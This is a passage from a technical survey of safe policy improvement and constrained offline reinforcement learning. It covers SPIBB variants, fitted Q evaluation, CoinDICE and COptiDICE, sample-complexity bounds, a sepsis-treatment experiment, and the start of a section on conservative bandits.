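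When the new policy copies the baseline through a run of uncertain pairs, the proof treats that run as one long step, so only the well-sampled decisions need separate estimates. A policy's value in the estimated model then differs from its true value by at most half of the first term, and this error can occur for both the new policy and the baseline. The baseline must have collected the data, because otherwise there would be no record of what happens during those long steps.

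### A threshold of 33 million visits

How large must the threshold be? Laroche and colleagues test SPIBB on a 5×5 grid with 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the error probability is 5% and the permitted loss is a tenth of $V_{\max}$. Leaving out the estimated improvement, the theorem requires

$$N_\wedge\ \ge\ 2\left(\frac{4}{0.1\times 0.05}\right)^2\ln\frac{2\times25\times4\times2^{25}}{0.05}\ =\ 2\times 800^2\times 25.6\ \approx\ 32.8\text{ million}$$

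visits to every pair whose probability the algorithm may change. The proof contains a factor of 2 that its authors suspect is unnecessary. Without it, the number drops to 8.2 million. The term $2^{25}$ looks alarming but only triples the result, since it sits inside a logarithm. Most of the number comes from the square of 800, which reflects the horizon and the required precision.

The experiments mostly use thresholds between 5 and 20 visits. At 20 visits, the first term of the bound is $128V_{\max}$, and the estimated improvement can lower the bound by at most $2V_{\max}$. Since the values of two policies can never differ by more than $2V_{\max}$, the theorem does not rule out any loss at these thresholds. Without an estimated improvement, it starts to rule out some losses at about 82,000 visits. With a threshold of 33 million, the algorithm would return the baseline for almost any realistic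 log.

The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and his co-authors generated 100,000 data sets on the grid, where the baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6, and averaged the results over the worst 1%. Optimizing the estimated model without restriction beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large data sets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice. SPIBB's average over its worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except for a slight drop below it at low thresholds with only 10 episodes. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB was not completely safe at thresholds of up to 10 with 20 episodes or fewer.

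### Small changes under uncertainty

A threshold treats 49 visits and 50 visits as entirely different. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget $\epsilon$ for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The new policy, called Soft-SPIBB, can change the probability of a rarely tried action a little or the probability of a well-tried action a lot. One choice for the error is $e(s,a)=\sqrt{2\ln(2SA/\delta)/N(s,a)}$, which lacks the factor $2^S$. In the drug example with 600 logged episodes, this error is 0.38 for the strong action and 0.13 for the mild one. With a budget of 0.1, the new policy can raise the probability of the strong action from 10% to about 30%.

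Their main theorem bounds the loss by $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, starting from any state. It requires the policy to be advantageous, meaning that in every state of the estimated model, choosing one action by the new policy and then following the baseline is at least as good as following the baseline throughout. The proof writes the difference between the two policies as a sum over the states that the new policy visits:

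$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a).$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted expected number of visits to $s$ under the new policy, and $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the baseline. We can write $Q^{\pi_b}$ as its estimate plus an error. The estimated part is nonnegative because the policy is advantageous. The budget limits the error part to $\epsilon V_{\max}$ per visit, and the discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

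One step of this proof needs a further argument. It bounds the error in $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ with Hoeffding's inequality, as if the estimate were an average of $N(s,a)$ independent returns. But the estimate comes from the whole model, so it also contains errors from later states, which the inequality alone does not cover.

The full Soft-SPIBB algorithm is also not guaranteed to produce an advantageous policy, though Nadjahi and colleagues note that it does if it stops after one round of improvement. For the full version, they prove a second bound that grows with the cube of the horizon. This bound assumes that the average error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current error, or 1.05 times at a discount factor of 0.95. The assumption fails easily. Suppose a state can be entered only through one state-action pair, and the baseline there chooses between two actions with probabilities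 90% and 10%. The visits divide in the same proportions, so the average error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.9}+\sqrt{0.1}=1.26$.

In experiments on randomly generated processes with 50 states, Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was close to optimal. Stopping Soft-SPIBB after one round made it no safer and somewhat reduced its improvement on large logs. These runs used a budget of 2, for which the main theorem bounds the loss at 40 times $V_{\max}$ with a discount factor of 0.95. Lowering that bound to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ requires a budget of 0.005. On the 25-state grid, moving all the probability from one action to another within the smaller budget requires about 2.7 million visits to each action, which is fewer than SPIBB's theorem requires but still impractical.

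### When nobody knows the baseline

All of this requires the baseline's action probabilities, and hospital records contain treatments, not probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them by counting: if an action follows 30 of 100 visits to a state, its estimated probability is 0.3. The price is an extra loss of at most

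$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3SA+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

and an extra error probability of $2\delta'$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step and $n$ is the number of episodes. The number of steps does not help, because a few very long episodes can all miss the same part of the system. With 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta'=0.05$, keeping the extra loss below a tenth of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ takes about 62,000 episodes.

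The proof requires independent episodes from a single policy. It also uses the same log to estimate the baseline and to measure the error in that estimate, and the argument that this overlap can only help is informal. Adaptive data collection would break the independence requirement and affect the visit counts.

Simão and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities, where none of the theorems apply. They generated 1,000 logs of each size and measured how often the new policy beat the baseline:

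| Method | Baseline probabilities | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated by a neural network | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Unrestricted deep learning | Not used | 0.1% | 7.6% |

Estimating the baseline made little difference with the larger logs. With the smaller logs, about a quarter of the Soft-SPIBB policies failed to beat the baseline when it was estimated, compared with 1% when its probabilities were known.

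### Several signals at once

Satija and colleagues explain that running SPIBB on the reward minus a weighted cost protects neither the reward nor the cost, because a large gain in reward can offset a large increase in cost. In the drug example, taking the strong action more often raises the expected reward and the expected cost by the same amount. If the reward counts double, the best policy is "always strong", and the cost rises from the baseline's 0.14 to 0.5. If the cost counts double, the best policy is "always mild", and the reward falls from 0.44 to 0.4. With equal weights, every policy scores exactly 0.3. The best policy within the cost limit takes the strong action with probability 0.625, and no weight makes it the only optimum.

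Their algorithm, Multi-Objective SPIBB, keeps the weights as a statement of what the user wants but adds a separate constraint for each signal. Let $\hat A_r(s,a)$ be the estimated advantage of an action, that is, how much more reward it brings than the baseline's average choice in state $s$ if the baseline takes over afterwards, and let $\hat A_c(s,a)$ be the same for cost. In every state, the algorithm solves a linear program:

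$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\quad&\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[\lambda_r\hat Q_r(s,a)-\lambda_c\hat Q_c(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)|\le\epsilon,\\ &\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat A_r(s,a)\ge0,\qquad \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat A_c(s,a)\le0,\end{aligned}$$

where $\hat Q_r$ and $\hat Q_c$ are the estimated total reward and cost under the current policy, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ are the user's weights. Each further cost adds one more constraint of the last kind. The baseline always satisfies them all, so the program always has a solution.

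One round of improvement automatically satisfies the advantage condition when there is a single reward, but not necessarily when there are several signals, because their weighted sum can improve while one of them gets worse. The program imposes the constraints relative to the baseline in every round, so the final policy satisfies them too. This also closes the gap in the full Soft-SPIBB algorithm.

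Proposition 3.1 follows by applying the main Soft-SPIBB theorem to each signal. With probability at least $1-\delta$, from every state, the new policy's reward is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's, and each of its costs exceeds the baseline's by at most the same amount. Adding signals hardly widens the error bounds, which grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of signals. The proposition also relies on the doubtful use of Hoeffding's inequality.

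The constraints are stricter than a CMDP requires. A CMDP's cost limit applies to the whole episode, so a good policy may incur more cost in one state and offset it in another. The linear program rules this out because it allows no state a higher estimated cost than under the baseline. In the drug example, only the baseline satisfies the constraints. The strong action has an advantage of +0.36 in both reward and cost, and the mild action has −0.04 in both. The reward constraint therefore requires the strong action at least 10% of the time, and the cost constraint allows it at most 10% of the time, which is the baseline's rate.

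Satija and colleagues add a remark on how to use a fixed cost limit instead. SPIBB's theory bounds the error in the estimated difference between two policies. If $\xi$ is that error bound, a policy respects the limit $\ell$ whenever

$$J_c(\pi_b)+\big[\hat J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi_b)\big]+\xi\ \le\ \ell.$$

The baseline's cost $J_c(\pi_b)$ is easy to bound because the baseline produced the log. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

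For the 50–50 target policy in the drug example, which has one state and one step, the condition is $0.14+0.16+\xi\le0.35$. Suppose the estimates are exact and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the baseline's cost and each action's side-effect rate, with the 5% error probability divided equally among the three bounds. Then about 5,900 logged rounds are enough, compared with 15,000 for importance sampling with the same inequality. On the 25-state grid with a threshold of 20, however, $\xi$ is so large that no policy could satisfy the condition.

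### Pits and sepsis

Satija and his co-authors tested Multi-Objective SPIBB on the same grid worlds as their version of the high-confidence procedure. Each grid has 10×10 cells, and each cell has a 30% chance of being a pit. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner and −1 for any other step, and a second signal counts the steps spent in pits. The baseline mixes the optimal policy with random moves in one of four proportions. Across these baselines and three sets of weights, Multi-Objective SPIBB did worse than the baseline on at least one signal in fewer than 10% of runs, whatever the amount of data. A variant that kept the advantage constraints but dropped the error budget often failed on small logs, because the estimated advantages were unreliable. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the high-confidence procedure did with the same data.

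The experiment used budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. Even at 0.01, Proposition 3.1 allows cost to increase by $V_{\max}$, the entire range of the pit signal, so the low failure rates are again an experimental finding. Failure was also defined relative to the baseline, so a policy that exceeded the task's nominal limit of two steps in pits did not count as a failure if the baseline was no better.

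The second experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Satija and his co-authors grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The cost was 10 for every treatment that doctors had chosen fewer than 10 times in that state. They divided the records at random ten times, learned from 70%, tuned on 10% and evaluated on the rest with the doubly robust estimator:

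| Weights on survival and cost | Method | Survival reward | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| – | Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1 and 0 | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1 and 0 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1 and 1 | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 1 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 1 | Multi-Objective SPIBB | 76.1 | 0.07 |

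Whenever a signal had no weight, maximizing the weighted sum made that signal worse than under the doctors' policy. Multi-Objective SPIBB never made either signal worse. With equal weights, it found a policy with a survival reward of 86.8 and a lower cost than the doctors'. Oddly, it reached only 66.1 when maximizing survival alone under the same kind of constraints, so the search evidently missed a better policy, perhaps because the tuning chose a smaller budget.

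The survival figures are suspect because a reward of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients survive, compared with about 82% under the doctors. Satija and his co-authors warn that such estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that none of these policies is ready for use.

The comparison of the treatments does not depend on those estimates. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states. The policy that maximized survival alone recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, often in large doses, while the Multi-Objective SPIBB policy with equal weights recommended them in 93.

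Satija and his co-authors got a survival reward of 86.8 by treating rarity as a cost, with a cutoff of 100 records per treatment in each state. When they instead deleted every treatment below that cutoff from the data before learning, ordinary optimization reached only 11.3.

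## 2019 to 2022: Estimating costs with value functions and density ratios

Visit counts help only if the same states recur. A car's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so Multi-Objective SPIBB would treat nearly every state as unexplored. Two families of methods estimate costs in such systems without counting visits or knowing the propensities. One fits a function that predicts the future cost of each action. The other estimates the ratio between how often the target policy visits each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data.

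### Fitted Q evaluation

Le and colleagues proposed fitted Q evaluation as the cost estimator in their work on learning from logged data under cost limits. The log consists of $n$ records, each with a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a cost $c_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. Let $F$ be a class of functions, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The method starts from any function $Q_0$ in $F$ and repeats two steps for $k=1,\dots,K$:

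$$y_i=c_i+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a),\qquad Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

The first step adds the observed cost to the discounted cost predicted for following the target policy $\pi$ from the next state onwards. The second step is ordinary regression. If $Q_0=0$, then $Q_1$ predicts the cost of one step, $Q_2$ the cost of two steps, and so on. The final estimate averages $Q_K$ over the initial states and the target policy's actions.

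In the drug example, the regression computes the side-effect rate of each action, and the estimate weights each rate by 0.5. With $n$ logged rounds, its variance is about $0.65/n$, the same as for a doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. Fitted Q evaluation's advantage over importance sampling grows with episode length because it never multiplies ratios across steps. But if no function in $F$ matches the true costs, the estimate has a bias that remains no matter how large the log is.

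### A game between a policy and its cost limits

To choose a policy, Le and his co-authors turn the constrained problem into a game. With $m$ costs and a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ for each limit $\ell_i$, the players compete over

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-\ell_i\big).$$

One player chooses the policy to make $L$ large, and the other chooses the multipliers to make it small. Each round has three steps:

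1. Fitted Q iteration learns a policy that maximizes the reward minus the weighted costs. It uses the same regression, but assumes the best next action instead of the target policy's.
2. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the reward and each cost of the new policy.
3. The multipliers of violated limits rise and the others fall, while their sum stays at or below a bound $B$.

The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by departing from the average play so far. The result is a mixture of all the policies learned, and the user picks one at random for each episode.

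The drug example shows why the mixture matters. With multiplier $\lambda$, the strong action scores $0.8-0.5\lambda$ and the mild one $0.4-0.1\lambda$. The best response is "always strong" when $\lambda$ is below 1, which exceeds the cost limit and raises the multiplier. It is "always mild" when $\lambda$ is above 1, which lowers the multiplier. The best response keeps switching, but the share of rounds with "always strong" approaches 62.5%, and mixing the two policies in that proportion is optimal.

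If all estimates are exact and the game ends with a gap of at most $\omega$, the final mixture exceeds a limit by at most $1/B$ times the sum of $\omega$ and the range of the total reward. This is because the second player could put the whole bound $B$ on the violated limit and gain $B$ times the excess. The end-to-end theorem of Le and colleagues has a larger term, $2(R_{\max}+BC_{\max}+\omega)/B$, where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest one-step reward and cost. As printed, this term never drops below $2C_{\max}$, although according to the accompanying text the limits are approximately satisfied for large $B$. The extra $BC_{\max}$ appears to be an error. A large $B$ also requires many rounds and records, whose numbers grow with $B^2$ and $B^4$ respectively in the theorem.

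### Concentrability

The estimates are not exact, of course. For fitted Q evaluation, Le and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d_F+\epsilon)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}C_{\max}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

if the number of records is at least of order $C_{\max}^4/\epsilon^2$, times a factor for the complexity of $F$. The last term comes from stopping after $K$ rounds and soon becomes negligible. The number $d_F$ measures how badly $F$ can fail to represent the regression targets. The remaining constant $\beta$ is the concentrability coefficient, which describes coverage.

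For each number of steps $t$, let $\beta(t)$ be the largest ratio between the probability that some sequence of policies reaches a state-action pair after $t$ steps and the probability of that pair in the data. The coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios,

$$\beta=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{t\ge1}t\,\gamma^{t-1}\beta(t),$$

and the theorem assumes that it is finite. In the drug example, the worst policy for this purpose is "always strong", which takes the strong action 10 times as often as the data do. The coefficient is therefore 10, even though the ratio for the 50–50 target policy is only 5.

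Le and colleagues write that the coefficient $\beta$ is finite for any system with finitely many states and actions, but this assumes the data include every reachable state-action pair. Even with one state and two actions, $\beta$ is infinite if the behavior policy never chooses the strong action. They also mention a process that works like a combination lock, for which $\beta$ can grow without limit and both fitted Q methods need exponentially many records. Random choices open a lock with 20 steps and two choices per step about once in a million episodes.

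$\beta$ generally can't be estimated either. In a small system where every pair appears often in the log, the frequency of the rarest pair gives an upper limit on $\beta$. But if a pair is missing from 600 independent records, its probability under the data distribution could be 0.5% or zero, so the ratio could be infinite. With camera images, almost all pairs are missing. Le and colleagues acknowledge that $d_F$ can't generally be estimated either, and their end-to-end theorem assumes that it is zero.

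The bound therefore holds for finite samples, but a user cannot compute it, and the algorithm compares the limit with a plain estimate of the cost. The theorem for fitted Q iteration states its constants when $d_F=0$. For the 25-state grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a table of 100 values as the function class, the theorem requires about $7\times10^{14}$ logged records to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total, even if $\beta$ has its smallest possible value of 1.

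### A frozen lake and a racetrack

Le and colleagues used far less data in their experiments. In the first, an agent crosses an 8×8 grid of ice with holes in it, and the cost is the probability of falling into a hole. The log contained 5,000 episodes from a policy that often moved at random. The cost limit was 0.1, about three quarters of that policy's cost. The learned policies stayed within the limit in every test and reached the goal almost as often as an online learner trained without a limit.

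In the second experiment, a simulated car had to drive around a track using only 96×96-pixel images, with 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The two costs were the amount of braking and the distance from the center of the lane. The log held about 1,500 episodes with 94,000 records, and each limit was about 75% of the cost an unconstrained online learner incurred. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early rounds, but then met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained learner. Le and his co-authors also tried the simpler approach of fixing the multipliers in advance and learning once, but only about 10% of the policies learned over a grid of multipliers met both limits.

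They also compared estimators on random subsets of the logs, from 10% to 100% of the records, with 30 repetitions each. Fitted Q evaluation did about as well as the doubly robust estimators on the lake and was much more accurate on the racetrack. Per-decision importance sampling usually estimated the cost on the racetrack as 0. The target policy there is deterministic, so a single logged action that differs from its choice makes all later weights in the episode zero, and an episode can last 469 steps.

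### Weighting records by density ratios

The second family avoids these products by comparing visits instead of episodes. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the target policy spends at a pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of the records at that pair. Their ratio $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ is the density ratio, and

$$(1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\mathbb E_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big],$$

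where $\mathbb E_D$ averages over the data distribution. If the drug decision is repeated ten times, the largest importance weight is almost 10 million, but the density ratio of the strong action is still 5.

The ratios have to come from the data. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, use the fact that visits must balance. For every function $\varphi$ of states and actions, the correct ratios satisfy

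$$\mathbb E\big[(1-\gamma)\varphi(s_0,a_0)+w(s,a)\big(\gamma\varphi(s',a')-\varphi(s,a)\big)\big]=0,$$

where $s_0$ is an initial state and the target policy chooses $a_0$ and $a'$. If $\varphi$ is 1 at one pair and 0 elsewhere, the equation says that the visits to that pair equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other pairs. No propensities appear in it.

With infinitely many states, one can impose the equation only for a limited set of functions. Dai and his co-authors show that the resulting error is at most twice the error of these functions' best approximation to the target policy's action values. This error always makes the estimate too high, which is cautious when estimating a cost but dangerous when estimating a reward.

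### CoinDICE and its confidence interval

CoinDICE turns an estimate into an interval by changing the weights of the $n$ records, which are normally $1/n$ each. It allows every weighting whose divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) from equal weights is at most $\xi/n$. Solving the balance equations under each weighting gives a value, and the smallest and largest of these values are the ends of the interval. CoinDICE finds them by solving two optimization problems, whereas a bootstrap would have to solve the estimation problem for each of its many resampled data sets.

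Dai and colleagues prove that the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches $\Pr(\chi^2_1\le\xi)$ as $n$ grows, where $\chi^2_1$ is the square of a standard normal variable. Setting $\xi=3.84$ makes this limit 95%. The proof requires independent records and a unique solution to the balance equations. In the drug example, with 600 logged rounds and an estimate of 0.30, the upper end of the interval is about 0.39 when computed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice. Lowering the upper end to the cost limit of 0.35 takes about 2,000 rounds, compared with 15,000 for Hoeffding's inequality with importance sampling.

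The price is that this theorem guarantees nothing at any particular $n$. New weights also cannot create events that the log lacks: if no side effect follows the strong action in a small log, no weighting shows one. (Dai and colleagues also claim a guarantee for finite samples, with corrections to the interval.)

### The upper cost estimate in COptiDICE

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, build density ratios into the search for a policy. Their starting point is the linear program over occupancy measures, with a penalty for straying from the data:

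$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \mathbb E_d[r]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_d[c]\le\hat c\ \text{ and the flow equations,}$$

where $D_f$ is a divergence, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\hat c$ is the limit on the average cost. For given multipliers, the best ratio $w$ has an explicit formula, which reduces the whole problem to one convex minimization. This avoids training a value function, a policy and multipliers against one another, which is often unstable.

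A first version simply required the estimated cost to respect the limit, and its policies often broke the limit in tests. Lee and colleagues therefore constrain an upper estimate instead. For fixed ratios $w$, it is the solution of

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb E_p\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon\ \text{ and the flow equations,}$$

where $\hat p$ gives all records equal weight and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution puts more weight on records with high costs, as far as $\epsilon$ allows.

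This is almost the upper end of the CoinDICE interval, but it lacks that interval's guarantee for two reasons. First, COptiDICE treats its current ratios as correct, whereas CoinDICE computes new ratios for every weighting. Second, the radius $\epsilon$ in COptiDICE is a tuning parameter, whereas CoinDICE sets the radius to $\xi/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. In the drug data, if $\epsilon$ stays at 0.01, the upper estimate for the target policy is about 0.41 with 600 rounds and still about 0.41 with a million. With neural networks, COptiDICE also computes the estimate on small batches of records, which introduces a bias that Lee and colleagues accept for speed. Because the formula takes the logarithm of an average, this bias tends to make the estimated cost too low. The upper estimate is therefore a conservative heuristic with no proven probability of covering the true cost.

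The upper estimate did help in experiments. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 random CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes. When the behavior policy's cost was 0.11, methods that stayed close to the data stayed close to a policy that was already over the limit, and all the comparison methods clearly exceeded the limit on average. COptiDICE generally met it but lost some reward on the smallest logs. These results are averages over all runs, so they do not show how often a single learned policy broke the limit. In simulated robot tasks with five runs each, the upper estimate also reduced violations, including on data in which only 20% of the episodes met the limit.

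### Projecting a policy onto the safe set

Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, handle reward and the cost limit in separate steps. The first step finds a policy with high reward, and can use any offline algorithm. The second step considers only policies that respect the cost limit, and finds the one whose occupancy measure is closest to that of the first policy.

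The safe policy closest to the highest-reward policy is not always the best safe policy. Suppose the drug example has a third action, no treatment, with reward and cost 0. The highest-reward policy is "always strong". If we measure distance by the amount of probability moved, the closest safe policy gives the strong drug 70% of the time and no treatment otherwise, for a reward of 0.56. A safe mix of the strong and mild drugs moves slightly more probability but earns 0.65.

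The paper's main addition is a finite-sample bound, adapted from the analysis of CoinDICE. It bounds a weighted sum of the policy's cost and its distance from the first policy, so it says less about the cost alone when the two policies are far apart. The probability that the bound fails is at most

$$6\exp\Big(c_1+2(d_1+d_2+d_3-1)\ln n-\frac{\xi}{18}\Big),$$

where $d_1,d_2,d_3$ measure the complexity of three function classes and $c_1$ is a further constant. Suppose each class has complexity 1 and $c_1$ is left out. For 600 records and 95% confidence, $\xi$ must then be about 550 instead of 3.84. Weightings within that radius can raise the estimated cost in the drug example to about 0.83, and the theorem adds a correction on top. The guarantee is real, but at this sample size it is of no practical use.

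Polosky and colleagues compared their projection method with Le and colleagues' method on a 5×5 grid, using 1,000 episodes of 250 random steps and 100 trials for each of five cost limits. Both methods met every limit. The average reward per step was 0.897 for the projection method and 0.821 for Le and colleagues' method. On a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, policies from Le and colleagues' method had 10.4% higher costs.

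### How many records the problem requires

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, replace the worst case over all policies with a condition on one optimal policy. Their single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^*$ is essentially the largest density ratio of that policy. In the drug example, it is $0.625/0.1=6.25$, compared with 10 for all policies. The difference can be much larger because the data need not cover dangerous actions that the optimal policy avoids.

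For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $m$ cost limits, they prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of records needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal total reward:

$$\text{sufficient: }\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\min\{S+m,SA\}\,C^*}{\phi^2(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}\right),\qquad \text{necessary: }\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\min\{S+m,SA\}\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The notation leaves out constants, and the first expression also leaves out logarithms. The term $S+m$ appears because some optimal policy uses at most that many state-action pairs. The number $\phi$ measures slack, meaning that some policy must stay below every limit by at least $\phi/(1-\gamma)$. According to the abstract, the bounds match up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the gap also depends on $\phi$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $\phi=0.25$, the bounds differ by a factor of 320.

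With enough records, the learned policy satisfies every limit with high probability. The algorithm considers only occupancy measures whose density ratios stay below a cap, which controls the variance, and it tightens every limit by a small margin to allow for the remaining error. The method needs slack because of this margin. Chen, Zhang and Wen prove that without slack, every algorithm has a positive expected violation on some problem.

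Because the coefficient is unknown in practice, they also give an adaptive version that starts with a low cap, checks whether the resulting policy is valid and safe, and doubles the cap until the reward stops improving. With high probability, it stops before the cap exceeds $4C^*$ and returns a safe policy, although the reward may fall short by more than $\epsilon$ if the cap is still too low when it stops.

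A further theorem covers records from one long run of a single behavior policy instead of independent records. The required number of records then grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current state. This is still fixed data collection because the policy never changes, even though the records depend on one another.

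### Weaker coverage for large systems

The bounds of Chen, Zhang and Wen apply to systems whose states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, still require the data to cover one optimal policy, but allow general function classes. Both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink in proportion to $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$, which they present as an improvement by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ over earlier work. Compared with Chen, Zhang and Wen, the improvement comes from the units: *Safe and Efficient* measures reward per step, while the earlier bound concerns the discounted total, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. In the same units, both bounds depend on the horizon in the same way. The number of records required in *Safe and Efficient* also grows with the square of the largest density ratio allowed, instead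 of in direct proportion to $C^*$.

Their method still needs the behavior policy's probabilities to turn density ratios into a policy. COptiDICE avoids this in continuous systems by imitating the logged actions, weighting each record by its ratio. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove that this weighted imitation can fail. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, the ratios lead to the optimal policy if the data distribution is known, but weighted imitation on a finite log picks the worse policy with constant probability.

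The algorithm of Ko and colleagues treats the policy as a separate variable in the optimization, so it never has to extract one. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs a number of records proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to find a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and whose costs exceed the limits by at most $\epsilon$. This guarantee requires a function class that contains the action values of every policy, and the user must know an upper bound on the density ratio of an optimal policy. Ko and colleagues also explain that the game of Le and colleagues needs broad coverage because updating the multipliers requires evaluating every policy it tries, including those that the data hardly cover.

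All the finite-sample results in the table assume a data distribution that does not change as records accumulate.

| Method | Guarantee for the cost | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation and game (Le and colleagues) | Finite-sample error bound with constants that users cannot compute | Independent records that cover all policies |
| CoinDICE | Interval with the stated coverage as the log grows; finite-sample version with corrections | Independent records |
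| COptiDICE | None proven; conservative heuristic | Every state-action pair has positive probability |
| Constrained Offline Policy Optimization | Finite-sample bound on a weighted sum of cost and distance | Independent records and bounded density ratios |
| Chen, Zhang and Wen | No violation, with high probability, for finite samples | Independent records or one long run of a fixed policy; coverage of an optimal policy; slack in the limits |
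| Zhang and colleagues | Violation of order $1/\sqrt n$ for finite samples | Independent records that cover an optimal policy; known behavior policy |
| Ko and colleagues | Violation of at most about $\epsilon$ with order $1/\epsilon^2$ records | Independent records that cover an optimal policy, with a known bound on the ratio |

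## 2016 to 2026: Keeping within the cost limit while learning online

An online learner changes its policy after every episode, using the data it has collected so far. To stay within a cost limit throughout, it needs an upper bound on the cost of each new policy before running it. Its data come from earlier policies, so it has to solve an off-policy evaluation problem once per episode.

### Earning a budget

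Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied the version with one state and one step. Their example is a company that wants to test new content for its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. The default action has average reward $\mu_0$, and $K$ other actions have unknown average rewards. If $\mu_{a_i}$ is the average reward of the action in round $i$, the learner must satisfy

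$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_{a_i}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\quad\text{for every round } t.$$

The budget is the left side minus the right side, and each round with the default action adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. In every round, UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, proposes the action with the highest upper confidence bound. The learner then calculates what the budget would be after this action, using lower confidence bounds in place of the unknown averages. It takes the proposed action if the result is at least zero, and the default action otherwise.

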